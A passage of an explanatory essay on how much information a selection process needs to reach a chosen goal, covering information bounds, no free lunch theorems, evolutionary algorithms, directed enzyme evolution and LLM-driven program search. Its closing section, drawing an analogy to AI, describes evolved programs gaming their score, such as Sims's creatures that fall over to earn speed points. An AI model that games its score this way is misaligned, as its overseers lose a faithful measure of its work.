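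People often miss the need for this link because they name the target after seeing the result. Someone who tosses thirty coins can always claim afterward that they wanted the sequence they got. If they had to write down a sequence first, they would match it about once in a billion rounds. People who marvel that evolution produced the rabbit are likewise naming the rabbit as the target after it evolved.

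The proof is about an average over goals, so a process can still meet a particular goal without being linked to it. For example, a process that makes only rabbits will meet the goal of getting a rabbit and fail to meet any other. But someone who wants a rabbit needs a reason to expect that the process will meet their goal rather than a different one.

### How strong the link has to be

*Mutual information* measures how many bits of information, on average, the goal gives about the output. It is zero if the two are independent. If there are 1,024 equally likely goals, each a different design, and the process always makes the design that is the goal, the mutual information is 10 bits.

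Let p be the share of designs that meet the goal and q the probability that the process succeeds. Then the mutual information between goal and output must be at least

q log₂(1/p) − h(q),

where h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). This is the *binary entropy*, the uncertainty about an event that happens with probability q, and it is never more than one bit.

Suppose the target is one design in 2^40, or about a trillion, and someone wants to reach it 90% of the time. The first term is 0.9 × 40 = 36 bits and h(0.9) is about 0.47, so the link must carry at least 35.5 bits.

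This proof follows *An information diffusion Fano inequality* (Braun and Pokutta, 2015). It compares two records of a long series of runs. The first lists the goal and output of each run. The second shuffles the outputs, so that each goal is paired with the output of an unrelated run. The success rate is q in the first record and, by the k/N argument, p in the second.

Mutual information is also the average evidence, in bits, that one line of the true record gives for having come from that record and not the shuffled one. Someone who learns only whether a run succeeded can't have more evidence than someone who reads the whole line. A success is q/p times as likely in the true record, so it gives log₂(q/p) bits of evidence. A failure gives log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p)) bits, which is negative when q is larger than p. Hence

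mutual information ≥ q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The right-hand side equals q log₂(1/p) − h(q) plus (1 − q) log₂(1/(1 − p)). The last term is never negative, so dropping it gives the bound. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) derives a family of similar bounds in much the same way.

These bits have to reach the process somehow. If it gets information about the goal only through answers to yes-or-no questions, it needs at least 36 answers, because each carries at most one bit. Most carry far less. A blind search that stops when a tester approves a design is linked to the goal through the tester. But when only one design in a trillion is right, a "no" rules out almost nothing, and the average answer carries about 4 × 10^-11 of a bit. Arthur's any-order lock gives much more information because it shows which wheels are right. Each trial reveals up to 5.4 bits about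 a phrase that takes 108 bits to specify, so opening the lock takes at least 20 trials on average, and the actual average is about 97.

The bound is only the minimum information a process needs, and a process can have plenty of information and still fail. In Valiant's model, for example, an engineer could work out the parity rules from records that are no use to selection. A saboteur who knows the goal and always avoids it also has a strong link to the goal.

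Montañez (2016), in *The Famine of Forte*, gives the example of a security team that expects an attack on one of a city's hundreds of landmarks. Without intelligence reports, the team can only spread its officers around the city. Good reports raise the chance that an officer is in the right place, but false ones can send everyone to the wrong side of the city. Montañez proves a slightly looser bound than the k/N argument gives, which would require 35 bits in the earlier example. His bound has an extra term for how predictable the goals are, whereas the k/N argument treats all goals as equally likely.

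### Goals that selection happens to share

People tend to want things that are strong, light or cheap, rather than designs picked at random from all the possible ones, and selection often favours the same qualities. An animal with heavy, brittle bones is at a disadvantage, and so is a firm whose pencils cost more and break more often than its rivals'.

Let g₁ be the chance that the goal includes design number 1, g₂ the chance that it includes design number 2, and so on. An unlinked process then succeeds with probability

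r₁g₁ + r₂g₂ + ….

If every goal contains k designs, the average of the g's is still k/N. The process beats chance if it tends to make designs that people want more often than average.

Suppose that 2^30 of 2^40 possible designs are strong, and that people want one particular strong design, which is equally likely to be any of the 2^30. A process that makes only strong designs will succeed about once in a billion attempts, compared with once in a trillion for a blind draw. That is a thousand times better, but the process still almost never succeeds. To succeed 90% of the time, it needs a link of at least 26.5 bits. (For predictable goals, Braun and Pokutta replace p with the success rate of the best single design, here 2^-30.) If the goal were equally likely to be any of the 2^40 designs, the minimum would be 35.5 bits, so a shared preference for strength lowers it by only 9 bits.

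A process that isn't aimed at a goal can still produce the features of that goal that it favours anyway. Someone who wanted evolution to produce rabbits could reasonably have expected animals that find food and fight off infections, because selection favours those abilities in almost any animal. Long ears and hopping would have been much less certain.

Selection can also favour the opposite of what people want. Doctors want bacteria that antibiotics can kill, but wherever they use antibiotics, resistant bacteria leave more descendants. Doctors would do better if the surviving strains were a random sample.

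In a market, some of the overlap isn't a coincidence. Pencil makers keep their costs down partly because buyers prefer cheap pencils and go elsewhere if they don't get them. The buyers' spending is therefore a link to their goal.

### No free lunch

A search with no link to the goal gets no information about it. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published the *no free lunch theorem*, which applies to searches that do get information, in the form of a score for every design they try. They proved that any two such search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to designs. The theorem assumes a finite number of designs and scores, and methods that never try the same design twice.

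We can check a small case by hand. There are three designs, A, B and C, and each is either good or bad, which makes eight possible assignments. One method always tries A, then B, then C. The other adapts. It starts with B, and if B is good it tries A and then C, but if B is bad it tries C and then A. The table gives the number of trials until each method finds a good design:

| Good designs | Fixed order | Adaptive |
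|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 1 | 2 |
| A only | 1 | 3 |
| B and C | 2 | 1 |
| B only | 2 | 1 |
| C only | 3 | 2 |
| None | Never | Never |

Across the eight assignments, each method succeeds on the first trial in four, on the second in two and on the third in one, and fails in one. Adapting therefore brings no advantage. If B is bad, four assignments remain, and A and C are each good in two of them. The same holds after any series of trials, so the results so far never give a reason to try one remaining design before another.

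The theorem therefore adds a condition to the k/N argument. The search must be able to check whether each design it tries meets the goal, and the results must also help predict which untried designs are more likely to meet it. If they don't, and only one design out of N is good, every method that avoids repeats takes (N + 1)/2 trials on average.

Equal performance doesn't require averaging over every assignment. In *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, Igel and Toussaint discuss a sharper version, in which all methods tie over a set of assignments exactly when the set is *closed under permutation*. In a closed set, shuffling the scores among the designs always gives another assignment in the set. The set "A only, B only, C only" is closed, but it stops being closed if "C only" is removed. A search that tries A and then B then needs 1.5 trials on average, while one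 that starts with C needs at least 2.5.

Closed sets are rare. With three designs, a closed set that contains one assignment must contain all the others with the same number of good designs. That number can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, so 2^4 − 1 = 15 of the 2^8 − 1 = 255 nonempty sets are closed. With ten designs, only about one set in 10^305 is closed.

That count doesn't settle much by itself, because nobody picks practical problems by drawing sets at random. Igel and Toussaint recognise this and give a better argument. Suppose four designs in a row score 1, 2, 3 and 4, so that neighbours never differ by more than 1. Shuffling the scores can put the 4 next to the 1. So if a set only contains problems where neighbouring designs never differ by the full range of scores, it isn't closed under shuffling and the theorem doesn't apply. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) goes further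 by proving that when neighbours tend to have similar scores, searching near good designs can beat blind search.

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state that the sharper version of the theorem also needs every assignment in the set to be equally likely. They work out what replaces these conditions when some assignments are more likely than others. According to *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009), the theorem also fails for methods that return to designs they have already tried. Natural selection does this constantly, since the same mutation can appear in many animals.

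But a search that escapes the theorem isn't necessarily good. On the set "A only, B only", a search that starts with A does better than one that starts with C. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, stresses that evidence that some problems are more likely than others is not enough, by itself, to choose a search. Over all possible assignments, a method that climbs toward high scores loses to one that heads for low scores as often as it wins. A method's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the problems it actually meets. Wolpert expresses this alignment as a sum much like r₁g₁ + r₂g₂ + …, in which one set of numbers describes the search and the other the world.

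### Must somebody design the link?

If a search works only when it suits its landscape, it is natural to ask where the match came from. William Dembski, a coauthor of the paper by Ewert and colleagues, used the no free lunch theorems in a 2002 book to argue against Darwinian evolution. He and the engineer Robert Marks later developed a measure called *active information*, which compares a search's chance of success q with the blind chance p:

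active information = log₂(q/p).

A search that succeeds half the time where a blind guess would succeed once in 1,024 has 9 bits of active information. Dembski and Marks hold that finding such a good search takes at least as much information as the search provides, so how the search was found still needs explaining. They call this the *conservation of information* and see it as evidence for an intelligent source.

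Montañez proves one version. He defines a problem as a goal paired with a source of information about it, such as a fitness landscape, and lists every possible pairing. Many of the landscapes lead nowhere near the goal they are paired with, so for any given search the average chance of success per trial is p. If p is 1/1,024, for example, the search can succeed at least half the time on at most one problem in 512, because more would raise the average above 1/1,024. In general, a search can gain b or more bits of active information on at most a fraction 2^−b of problems.

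One landscape also can't serve many goals. If each trial on a certain landscape has a 50% chance of landing on a rabbit, at most one other design can have a chance that high, however large the search space is. To have the same chance of finding any third design, someone would need a different landscape or a different search.

The mathematics is sound, but it gives the proportion of problems that are favourable, not the probability of encountering one. Only one of a die's six faces is a six, but a loaded die can still land on six nine times out of ten. Montañez is right that favourable problems are a small proportion of the list whatever distribution holds in the real world, but they may still occur most of the time. Concluding that evolution's landscape was improbably lucky requires assuming that all landscapes were about equally likely.

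The mathematician Olle Häggström criticized this step in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (2005), where he examined the assumptions of Dembski's model and concluded that the argument had no relevance to evolutionary biology. Dembski and Marks replied, and Häggström answered them in "Uniform distribution is a model assumption", an essay announced in The Panda's Thumb's *Häggström* (2007). As the title implies, treating all landscapes as equally likely is a claim about nature that needs evidence.

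The evidence indicates that evolution does not search a landscape with random scores. Human babies usually carry some new mutations, and most are healthy. If the scores were random, changing one letter of an animal's DNA would be as disruptive as changing them all, so practically no baby with a new mutation would survive.

Felsenstein and English argued that physics makes distant parts interact only weakly, so a small change to an organism usually has a small effect. This doesn't require anyone to know what an animal will look like. Strong links often arise without anyone arranging them. For example, a river's course carries a great deal of information about the shape of the land because water runs downhill.

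The conservation result leaves open why physics is so regular, because it is only about proportions in a list, not about what kind of cause could favour some entries over others.

### How much has to be right?

Jeavons (2022), a computer scientist at Oxford, makes a more careful case in *The Design of Evolutionary Algorithms*. He accepts that evolution may have produced living things but thinks its success depends on demanding preconditions. He draws on decades of experience with *evolutionary algorithms*, programs that solve problems by mutation and selection. These programs rarely work well until someone has adjusted them to the problem.

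Part of the difficulty is the landscape, meaning how scores differ between similar candidates. In Dawkins's weasel program, each letter adds to the score separately, so improving one never spoils another. Jeavons points out that very few possible landscapes are like this. Suppose the program scored each phrase by how plausible it was as a remark by Hamlet about clouds and weasels. Most strings of letters would score zero, and so would every string one letter away from them. Even a promising phrase such as "YONDER CLOUD ALMOST IN CAMEL" has no obvious one-letter improvement. A lock and key pose a similar problem, because changing either one alone stops the key from fitting.

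A programmer also has to choose the algorithm's population size, its mutation rate, and its rules for picking parents and combining them. Programmers often start with designs scattered at random across the whole space, which Jeavons considers a significant advantage. If biological landscapes turn out to suit evolution unusually well, he would count that as a further example of fine-tuning and as highly compatible with overall design.

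His preconditions are real, and earlier results in biology support several of them. Chatterjee and colleagues' work on flat fitness landscapes and Kaznatcheev's work on long paths to a fitness peak both show how badly selection can do when the landscape is unhelpful. But "compatible with design" is a weak conclusion, because the same facts are also compatible with ordinary physics and no designer.

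The comparison with programming also exaggerates how much tuning nature needs. A programmer adjusts the mutation rate because her first attempt didn't solve a particular problem, whereas evolution had no particular problem it needed to solve. Some of evolution's settings can also evolve, as they did in the *Pseudomonas* lineage that acquired an easily mutated stretch of DNA. This can't explain how the first things that copied themselves arose, because selection requires copying.

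### Reproduction and other people's goals

Jeavons himself notes that in a program, someone writes the fitness function before the search starts, whereas in biology, fitness measures how well organisms actually survived and reproduced. Natural selection therefore needs no designer to link it to reproduction. Organisms that leave more offspring become more common without anyone having to identify them.

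Evolution has no built-in link to a goal that someone chooses. Suppose a gardener wants a flower with a particular pattern, and only one possible plant in 2^40 has it. Left alone, the flowers will evolve whatever patterns attract bees. To get the pattern she wants, she has to make reproduction depend on it, by raising seedlings and letting only the closest match set seed.

If she raises eight seedlings from one parent each generation and keeps one, her choice carries at most 3 bits, so she needs at least 12 generations to supply the 35.5 bits for a 90% chance of success. She would probably need many more, because the seedlings will all look much like their parent and choosing between them may make little difference. She also has to judge the pattern itself, since choosing by a *stand-in measure* such as petal size would link the search to petal size instead of the pattern.

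The gardener's method works because she controls which plants reproduce. People who want something from a market usually have to pay for it or change what is profitable for someone else. Carnot's ministry paid when it needed a new pencil lead. The laundry next to the pencil factory had no influence on how much the factory made unless a charge or a payment tied the factory's profit to the fumes.

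## How much of the answer must whoever sets up the search supply?

Carnot could describe the pencil lead he wanted in a few words because Conté already knew a lot about graphite and clay. Random variation doesn't draw on such knowledge, so anyone who wants a particular design from it has to build the goal into the rule that determines which variants survive. If writing that rule takes as much knowledge as designing the thing, they might as well design it themselves.

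Toffoli (2000), in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*, argues that whoever sets up the search often has to supply much of the answer. Genetic algorithms are a common type of evolutionary algorithm in which the designs are usually strings of numbers or symbols. After thirty years they had become a useful but minor tool in engineering, and Toffoli wanted to explain why a method copied from nature was so much less impressive there than in nature.

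### The cheetah and the camera

Cheetahs evolved to be fast because faster cats left more offspring than their rivals. Toffoli points out that stealth or a different metabolism might have worked just as well. We can say the design was "for speed" only afterwards, and similar conditions might produce something quite different next time. A breeder who insists on speed rules out the other solutions, and with so few left, a beautiful design may not appear at all. Toffoli therefore calls it a statistical fallacy to expect evolution to do as well on demand as it does in the wild.

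Insisting on speed isn't always fatal, since breeders who did so got greyhounds and racehorses. Both came from animals that could already run, however. Toffoli's harder example is a film camera, which a genetic algorithm has to design from a supply of assorted materials. The engineer writes the *fitness function*, the rule that scores each design, and it has to meet three requirements:

- It must reward intermediate steps, in a suitable order, so that the search finishes in a reasonable time.
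- It must exclude things that look like cameras but don't work.
- It must be much easier to write than the camera is to design.

The easiest rule to write gives 1 to anything that takes photographs and 0 to everything else. Nothing that is only nearly a camera can pass, but practically every design scores 0, so selection can't guide the search.

The engineer could instead reward each working part, so that selection keeps it, just as the combination lock kept each correct letter. That would make the search far shorter, but the engineer would have to know which parts to reward.

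Partial credit also gives high scores to some designs that don't work. A camera with a fine lens, a smooth shutter and a small hole in the box could earn almost every point and still fog every film. To write a score that rejects it, the engineer has to know why the box must be light-tight and how the parts fit together. An engineer who can reward the right steps and reject designs like this one has already worked out much of the camera.

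Toffoli argues this from principle and gives no measurements. How badly the requirements conflict depends on the target. He accepts that selection could quickly produce a lens on its own, as in Nilsson and Pelger's calculation for the eye, because one simple measure can reward every improvement. A camera is harder because most of its parts do nothing useful until the others are there.

Nature sometimes avoids the difficulty by combining things that evolved separately. The complex cells of animals and plants began as partnerships between different bacteria. Selection had already adapted each partner to its own way of living, so only the combination needed adjusting. But Toffoli cautions that nobody can predict where such mergers will lead, which makes them little use to an engineer who has to deliver a specified result.

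### Races that set their own pace

Toffoli thinks natural selection also achieves little when its criterion stays fixed. Species last a few million years on average and hardly change in appearance during that time. Large changes need an environment that changes at the right pace, because species make only small adjustments when conditions change slowly and die out when the change is sudden and drastic.

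Rapid evolution requires an intermediate pace of change, which the weather or the landscape will rarely maintain for long. Changes that go back and forth also tend to cancel out. After 100 equal steps, each randomly forward or backward, a lineage will typically be only about 10 steps from where it started.

An *arms race* avoids this problem because the organisms themselves are the changing environment. When some trees grow taller than their neighbours, they catch more light and leave more offspring. The whole forest becomes taller, so a tree has to be taller still to gain an advantage. The height required can't rise too far too soon, because it rises only when the trees do. Toffoli's other example is crabs and oysters. If crabs become too good at crushing oysters, oysters become scarce and strong claws bring in less food. He suggests that races like these may account for most evolutionary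 change.

An arms race can keep selection going without anyone setting intermediate goals, but nobody chooses its direction. Trees competing for light grow taller, and a person who wanted more fruit might get less as the trees put their resources into trunks.

The pacing can also fail. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) reviews attempts to create arms races between evolving programs. Some succeeded impressively. In others, the competitors settled into a mediocre balance, cycled through the same strategies, or became so unequal that the race stopped.

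### Moving the goal on purpose

A programmer can also change the goal deliberately. In *Varying environments can speed up evolution*, Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007) counted the generations that initially random simulated populations needed to reach a given goal, and compared goals that changed over time with fixed goals. According to Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, changing goals can make evolution dramatically faster in simulations of logic circuits and RNA structures when each new goal shares its sub-problems with earlier ones.

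For example, suppose a circuit receives two pairs of binary digits. One goal is to output a 1 if the digits match in both pairs, and the other is to output a 1 if they match in at least one. A circuit for either goal has to compare the digits in each pair, and the goals differ only in how it combines the two results. If the goal keeps switching between these two, an evolving population of circuits can keep the parts that compare digits and change only the last step.

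*Facilitated Variation*, a related study, found that genomes evolved under such goals come to work this way. It describes positions in the genome where a small mutation greatly changes one part of the design but has little effect on the rest. The genome in effect stores information about past goals, which helps with a new goal only if it is related to them.

These results count against Toffoli's assumption that an engineer's score must stay fixed because the target does. But whoever chooses the series of goals must know, or guess, which ones share useful parts with the target. This requires less knowledge than the whole design would, but it is still some of the knowledge the engineer hoped to do without.

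### Leaving the goal out of the score

Lehman and Stanley tried removing the goal from the score. They evolved small neural networks, programs that turn sensor readings into movements, to steer a simulated robot through a maze. In one version, a robot scored higher the closer it finished to the goal. In a second, called *novelty search*, it scored higher the farther it finished from the nearest finishing points of other robots, including recorded points from earlier robots. A third version chose parents at random.

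| Maze | Scored by closeness to the goal | Scored by novelty | Parents chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs succeeded | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | Not tested |

(A later passage in the paper gives 4 successes instead of 3 for the goal-directed search in the hard maze.)

The hard maze is *deceptive*, meaning that the score leads the search away from the solution. Some dead ends come close to the goal, while the real route starts by leading away from it. A robot stuck in one of these dead ends therefore outscores a robot that has made a good start on the real route. Under novelty search, robots stop earning a high score for finishing in a dead end once robots have finished there a few times.

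The goal had no influence on which robots reproduced, yet novelty search reached it almost every time. This is consistent with the proof that a search needs a link to a chosen goal. Under that proof, a process that makes m different products can be up to m times as likely to succeed as a process that makes one, and the maze's walls left few distinct places to finish. Novelty search still worked when Lehman and Stanley divided the maze into 16 squares and treated all finishing points in a square as the same, although it took about three times as long. They also checked every robot against the goal, so they knew when to stop.

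The experimenters also supplied part of the answer by defining novelty as a robot finishing in a new place. When they measured novelty only by distance from the goal, so that all places equally far away counted as the same, the search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs. When the maze had no outer walls, a robot could always finish somewhere new by wandering further into the empty space outside, and it learned little about the maze.

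Novelty search also works outside mazes. Lehman and Stanley evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot that had 15 seconds to walk as far as possible. Novelty search produced robots that travelled 4.0 metres on average, compared with 2.9 metres when distance was the score. Most early controllers make the robot fall, and scoring by distance discards them even if their leg movements contain the start of a useful rhythm.

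Novelty search can therefore reach a chosen target when there are few enough kinds of behaviour to cover and each result is easy to test. It helps much less with finding one design among 2^40 if nearly all the others are also new and different.

### The skull that nobody ordered

Picbreeder was a website where people evolved pictures. Each picture came from a small network of mathematical functions that set the brightness of every point. The site showed variants of a picture, and the ones the user liked became the parents of the next generation. Users could also continue from other people's published pictures. One line of descent led through pictures resembling a crescent, a doughnut and a dish to a convincing skull.

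In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tried to re-evolve six Picbreeder images. They used the same software, but a computer now chose the parents by how closely each picture matched the target. Each target had 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations.

| Target | Generations it first took on Picbreeder | Runs that evolved it again |
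|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 of 20 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 |

A failed run went through 4.5 million pictures, with 150 in each generation. The skull's line of descent on Picbreeder had 74 generations of 15 pictures, or about 1,100 pictures in total.

Woolley and Stanley blame scoring by resemblance. The early ancestors of the eye looked nothing like an eye, so a more accurate measure of resemblance would have given them even lower scores. Even when the runs succeeded, the networks were needlessly complicated, because selection had added small corrections one at a time. The networks for the crescents used nearly four times as many connections as the original.

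But comparing 1,100 pictures with 4.5 million makes the goal-free search look better than it was. Picbreeder's users weren't trying to make a skull, and the 1,100 pictures are from the one line that happened to end in one. Woolley and Stanley made the skull a target only after it existed, like someone who tosses thirty coins and then asks for the same sequence again. They say that even a person would find it virtually impossible to evolve the skull again from scratch, and that users who arrive with a particular picture in mind often find the site frustrating.

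The experiment is good evidence that resemblance to a target can be a poor guide to reaching it, but it gives no reason to expect a search without a goal to find the same target. Woolley and Stanley suggest judging such a search by whether it keeps producing interesting pictures, which is a sensible test if any interesting picture will do.

A programmer could probably evolve the skull by rewarding resemblance to the crescent, then the doughnut, then the dish, much as rewards for simpler functions helped Avida's programs reach EQU. But this runs into Toffoli's conflict again, because only someone who had already seen the skull's ancestors would know which pictures to reward.

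### Breeding with a good test

People can reach a chosen target with little knowledge of the design if one measurement tracks the goal all the way. Researchers at the University of Illinois began breeding maize for oil in 1896, saving seed from the ears that contained the most. Over about a hundred generations, the average oil content rose from about 5% to about 20%. Animal breeders have had similar success with meat chickens, which at eight weeks old now weigh roughly four times as much as birds from 1950s lines.

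The maize and chicken breeders didn't need to know which genes to change. Oil content and weight already varied between individuals, and the breeders could easily identify slightly better ones by the same measure that defined the goal. The requirements that conflict for a camera didn't conflict here, because the breeders wanted more of something that maize and chickens already had.

*Directed evolution* applies this method to enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things. Researchers mutate the gene for an enzyme, make the variants in microbes, test them, and mutate the best again. In her Nobel lecture, *Innovation by Evolution*, Arnold (2018) gives the basic rule as "You get what you screen for." Her group directly measured the properties it wanted instead of letting the microbes' survival decide which enzymes to keep, because a microbe can thrive without an enzyme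 that works in industrial conditions.

One early target was a version of the protein-cutting enzyme subtilisin E that would work in a solvent that normally disables it. The group tested mutants in increasing concentrations of the solvent. The final enzyme worked as well in 60% solvent as the original did in none, a 256-fold improvement. Arnold notes that a good mutation may only double an enzyme's activity, and eight doublings make 256. The researchers could not explain how some of the mutations helped, let alone have planned them, so testing for this enzyme took far less knowledge than designing it would have.

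Arnold's group tested a few thousand variants at a time, so it could search thoroughly only within one or two mutations of the parent enzyme. It therefore needed a parent that already did the job weakly. The group later evolved enzymes for reactions unknown in biology, but it started with natural proteins that slightly catalyzed those reactions when chemists supplied synthetic ingredients.

Sometimes even the trace is hard to find. Treadell, Surman and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and evolution of an (R)-selective transaminase for production of sitagliptin*, wanted an enzyme that would make the diabetes drug sitagliptin from a simpler chemical. Their starting enzyme, from a fungus, made no detectable amount. However, it could slowly turn the drug back into that chemical, so they selected for the reverse reaction until the forward one appeared:

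| Mutations in the enzyme | Drug converted back in 24 hours | Drug made in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | None detected |
| One | 64% | None detected |
| Two | 100% | 3% |
| Four | No longer the test | 24% |

Treadell and colleagues chose the first mutation themselves, after comparing the enzyme's predicted structure with the structure of an enzyme already used for this drug. The mutation replaced a bulky amino acid that seemed to block the entrance to the *active site*, where the reaction happens. They then tried substitutions at 18 positions, and later at 24. Trying every other amino acid at 42 positions means testing about 800 variants, whereas a protein of 300 amino acids has about 43 trillion variants with four changes.

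Their choice of where to look made the search manageable, but they still couldn't predict which substitutions would work best. A 24% yield is too low for a factory, and they present the enzyme as a starting point for further work.

Industrial chemists had already evolved a different enzyme for sitagliptin. According to *Looking Back*, a history of enzymes in chemistry, this took 11 rounds, and the chemists gradually made the test conditions more like those of the real process. They also started with a shortened version of the chemical and then used the full one, which Chemistry World describes as walking the enzyme toward the desired activity. Toffoli wanted intermediate steps like these for his camera. The chemists needed chemical knowledge to choose their steps, but much less than they would have needed to design an enzyme from scratch.

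### When a language model proposes the variants

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, evolves computer programs. It differs from earlier genetic algorithms mainly in where the variants come from. A large language model, a system trained on an enormous amount of text and code, reads some of the better programs so far and writes modified versions. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes what the user has to provide, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the user's evaluator to a fitness function:

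| Part of the search | Who or what supplies it | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator, a program that scores other programs | Usually the user | The link to the goal |
| Instructions and a first program | The user | Expert advice and a place to start |
| New variants | The language model | Changes that are likely to run and make sense |
| Store of earlier programs | AlphaEvolve | Good programs of several kinds to build on |

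The store keeps some variety in features such as length and complexity, which may help for the same reason that novelty helped the robots.

Toffoli's requirements are easiest to meet when a goal is hard to reach but easy to check. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) notes that many scientific problems are like this. Zarankiewicz's problem in mathematics is a clear example. In its simplest form, the task is to put as many 1s as possible in a grid of 0s without ever having 1s in all four cells where two rows cross two columns.

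A grid of three rows and three columns can hold at most six 1s if every choice of two rows and two columns must include a 0 among the four places where they cross. There are nine such choices, and a single 0 covers four of them. Two 0s therefore cover at most eight, but three on a diagonal cover all nine. A grid of 20 rows and 20 columns has about 10^120 possible fillings, yet a computer can check any one of them by looking at 36,100 sets of four places.

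An evaluator for this problem takes only a few lines of code. It counts the 1s, which gives credit for progress, and rejects every grid that breaks the rule. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) reports new results on such problems from an AlphaEvolve-style search. A score that rises gradually doesn't guarantee a path to the best grid, since the maze robots had such a score too, but it lets selection favor better grids along the way.

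The language model's contribution is harder to measure. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the model as a mutation operator with knowledge of the field. Suppose one in a million random edits would improve a program, but one in a hundred of the model's suggestions would. Finding an improvement then takes about 100 trials instead of a million, so the model contributes about 13 bits per improvement. Much of that advantage comes from the people who wrote the text and code in its training data, most of whom did not know the user's goal.

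Toffoli's argument allows for this. He accepted any general method of smoothing a pass-or-fail score, as long as it came with the algorithm and the engineer didn't have to adapt it to each problem. A language model improves the variants instead of the score, but it too comes ready-made. The Zarankiewicz search used a model with no further training on the problem, though the original training data may have included papers about it. Each new user can supply only a small part of the enormous knowledge behind the search.

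Newer systems give language models more of the work. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* introduces DeepEvolve, which adds a research stage before the coding because a shortage of good ideas can slow the search. In AlphaEvolve, people designed the loop that selects earlier programs and asks for new ones. *AgentDiscover* (2026) removes most of that loop and lets an AI agent run the search, periodically clearing its working memory to reduce costs and encourage new ideas. A separate verifier still scores the results.

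Someone who wanted a camera from such a system could test designs in software that simulates light and moving parts. The simulator would contain much of the physics that Toffoli's engineer had to write into the score, and other people could reuse it for telescopes. The user would still have to decide how sharp the pictures should be and how much the camera may cost. A test that didn't check for stray light would also pass the box with a hole in it.

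## Do the products of selection aim at what they were selected for?

A better test would have rejected a camera that lets in stray light. But selection can also produce things with aims of their own, such as animals, and then even a perfect test may not be enough. Suppose a farmer breeds from the dogs that drive away the most foxes. He may get dogs that want to protect the hens, or dogs that like chasing anything that runs. Both kinds drive away foxes, so he can't tell which he has until he sees how they react to a running hen.

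### Wade's beetles

An animal that holds back from breeding leaves fewer offspring than neighbours that don't, so restraint should disappear from the group. In the 1960s some biologists believed that animals hold back so that their group doesn't use up its food, but this restraint could survive only if selection between groups outweighed selection within them.

Wade (1976), in *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, tested how strongly selection between groups could change the size of flour beetle populations. Every 37 days he counted the adults in each population. In one set he founded new populations from the largest, and in another from the smallest. In a control set, selection acted only among individual beetles. Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, give his results for the two selected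 sets after nine rounds:

| Populations Wade selected | Average number of adults after nine rounds |
|---|---|
| The largest | 178 |
| None (control) | Near 50 |
| The smallest | 20 |

The control populations had averaged over 200 adults at first, so selection among individuals was shrinking them. Selecting the largest populations mostly prevented that decline.

Flour beetles eat one another's eggs and young. This feeds the cannibal and removes competitors, but it leaves the group smaller. Cannibalism was more common in the populations selected to be small than in those selected to be large. Restrained breeding would also have kept numbers down, but selection within each group worked against restraint and favoured cannibalism.

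Yudkowsky (2008), in *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, uses the beetles to warn against predicting what selection will do by thinking of a solution one would like. He says eating the young hadn't occurred to the biologists who expected restraint. One commenter replied that this was too kind to humans, who have often responded to scarcity by enslaving their neighbours.

The result is more complicated than it usually sounds, because cannibalism was only one of four traits, including fecundity, that changed in Wade's beetles. Wade selected for populations with few adults and got them. Someone who wanted restraint would have been using population size as a proxy for it.

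Restraint can evolve when a group's success depends on it. Goldsby and colleagues had 400 groups of Avida's self-copying programs compete. Each program could earn a reward for only one of five tasks, and the rewards were unequal. At regular intervals, the researchers compared five groups at a time and copied the one that performed the widest range of tasks.

| Selection | Different tasks per group (maximum 5) |
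|---|---|
| Only among individuals | 0.77 |
| Only between groups | 4.46 |
| Both | 4.51 |
| Both, with 5% of offspring moving to another group | 2.99 |
| Both, with 20% moving | 2.05 |

In groups with several lineages, programs that did the most highly rewarded tasks limited their own reproduction, which let programs doing other tasks survive alongside them. The effect weakened when offspring moved between groups. Goodnight (2005) makes a similar point in *Multilevel selection* about Wade's experiment, where beetles from a chosen population stayed together instead of mixing with others. This may be why Wade's selection worked better than early models predicted.

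*The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about AI between an optimist and a pessimist, mentions that breeding from the hens that lay the most eggs in a shared coop can produce bullies, whose neighbours then lay fewer. To get a productive coop, a breeder can compare whole groups of hens instead. Goodnight lists a 1996 experiment in which William Muir successfully selected hens in groups for egg production.

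### Goodhart's law

Programs can exploit a score in ways its writer never considered. Joel Lehman and colleagues collected many examples from researchers in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). In one, Karl Sims was evolving simulated creatures to move across the ground and scored them by their average speed over a short trial. Some evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. They moved quickly as they fell, and the trial ended before their inability to walk could lower their average speed much.

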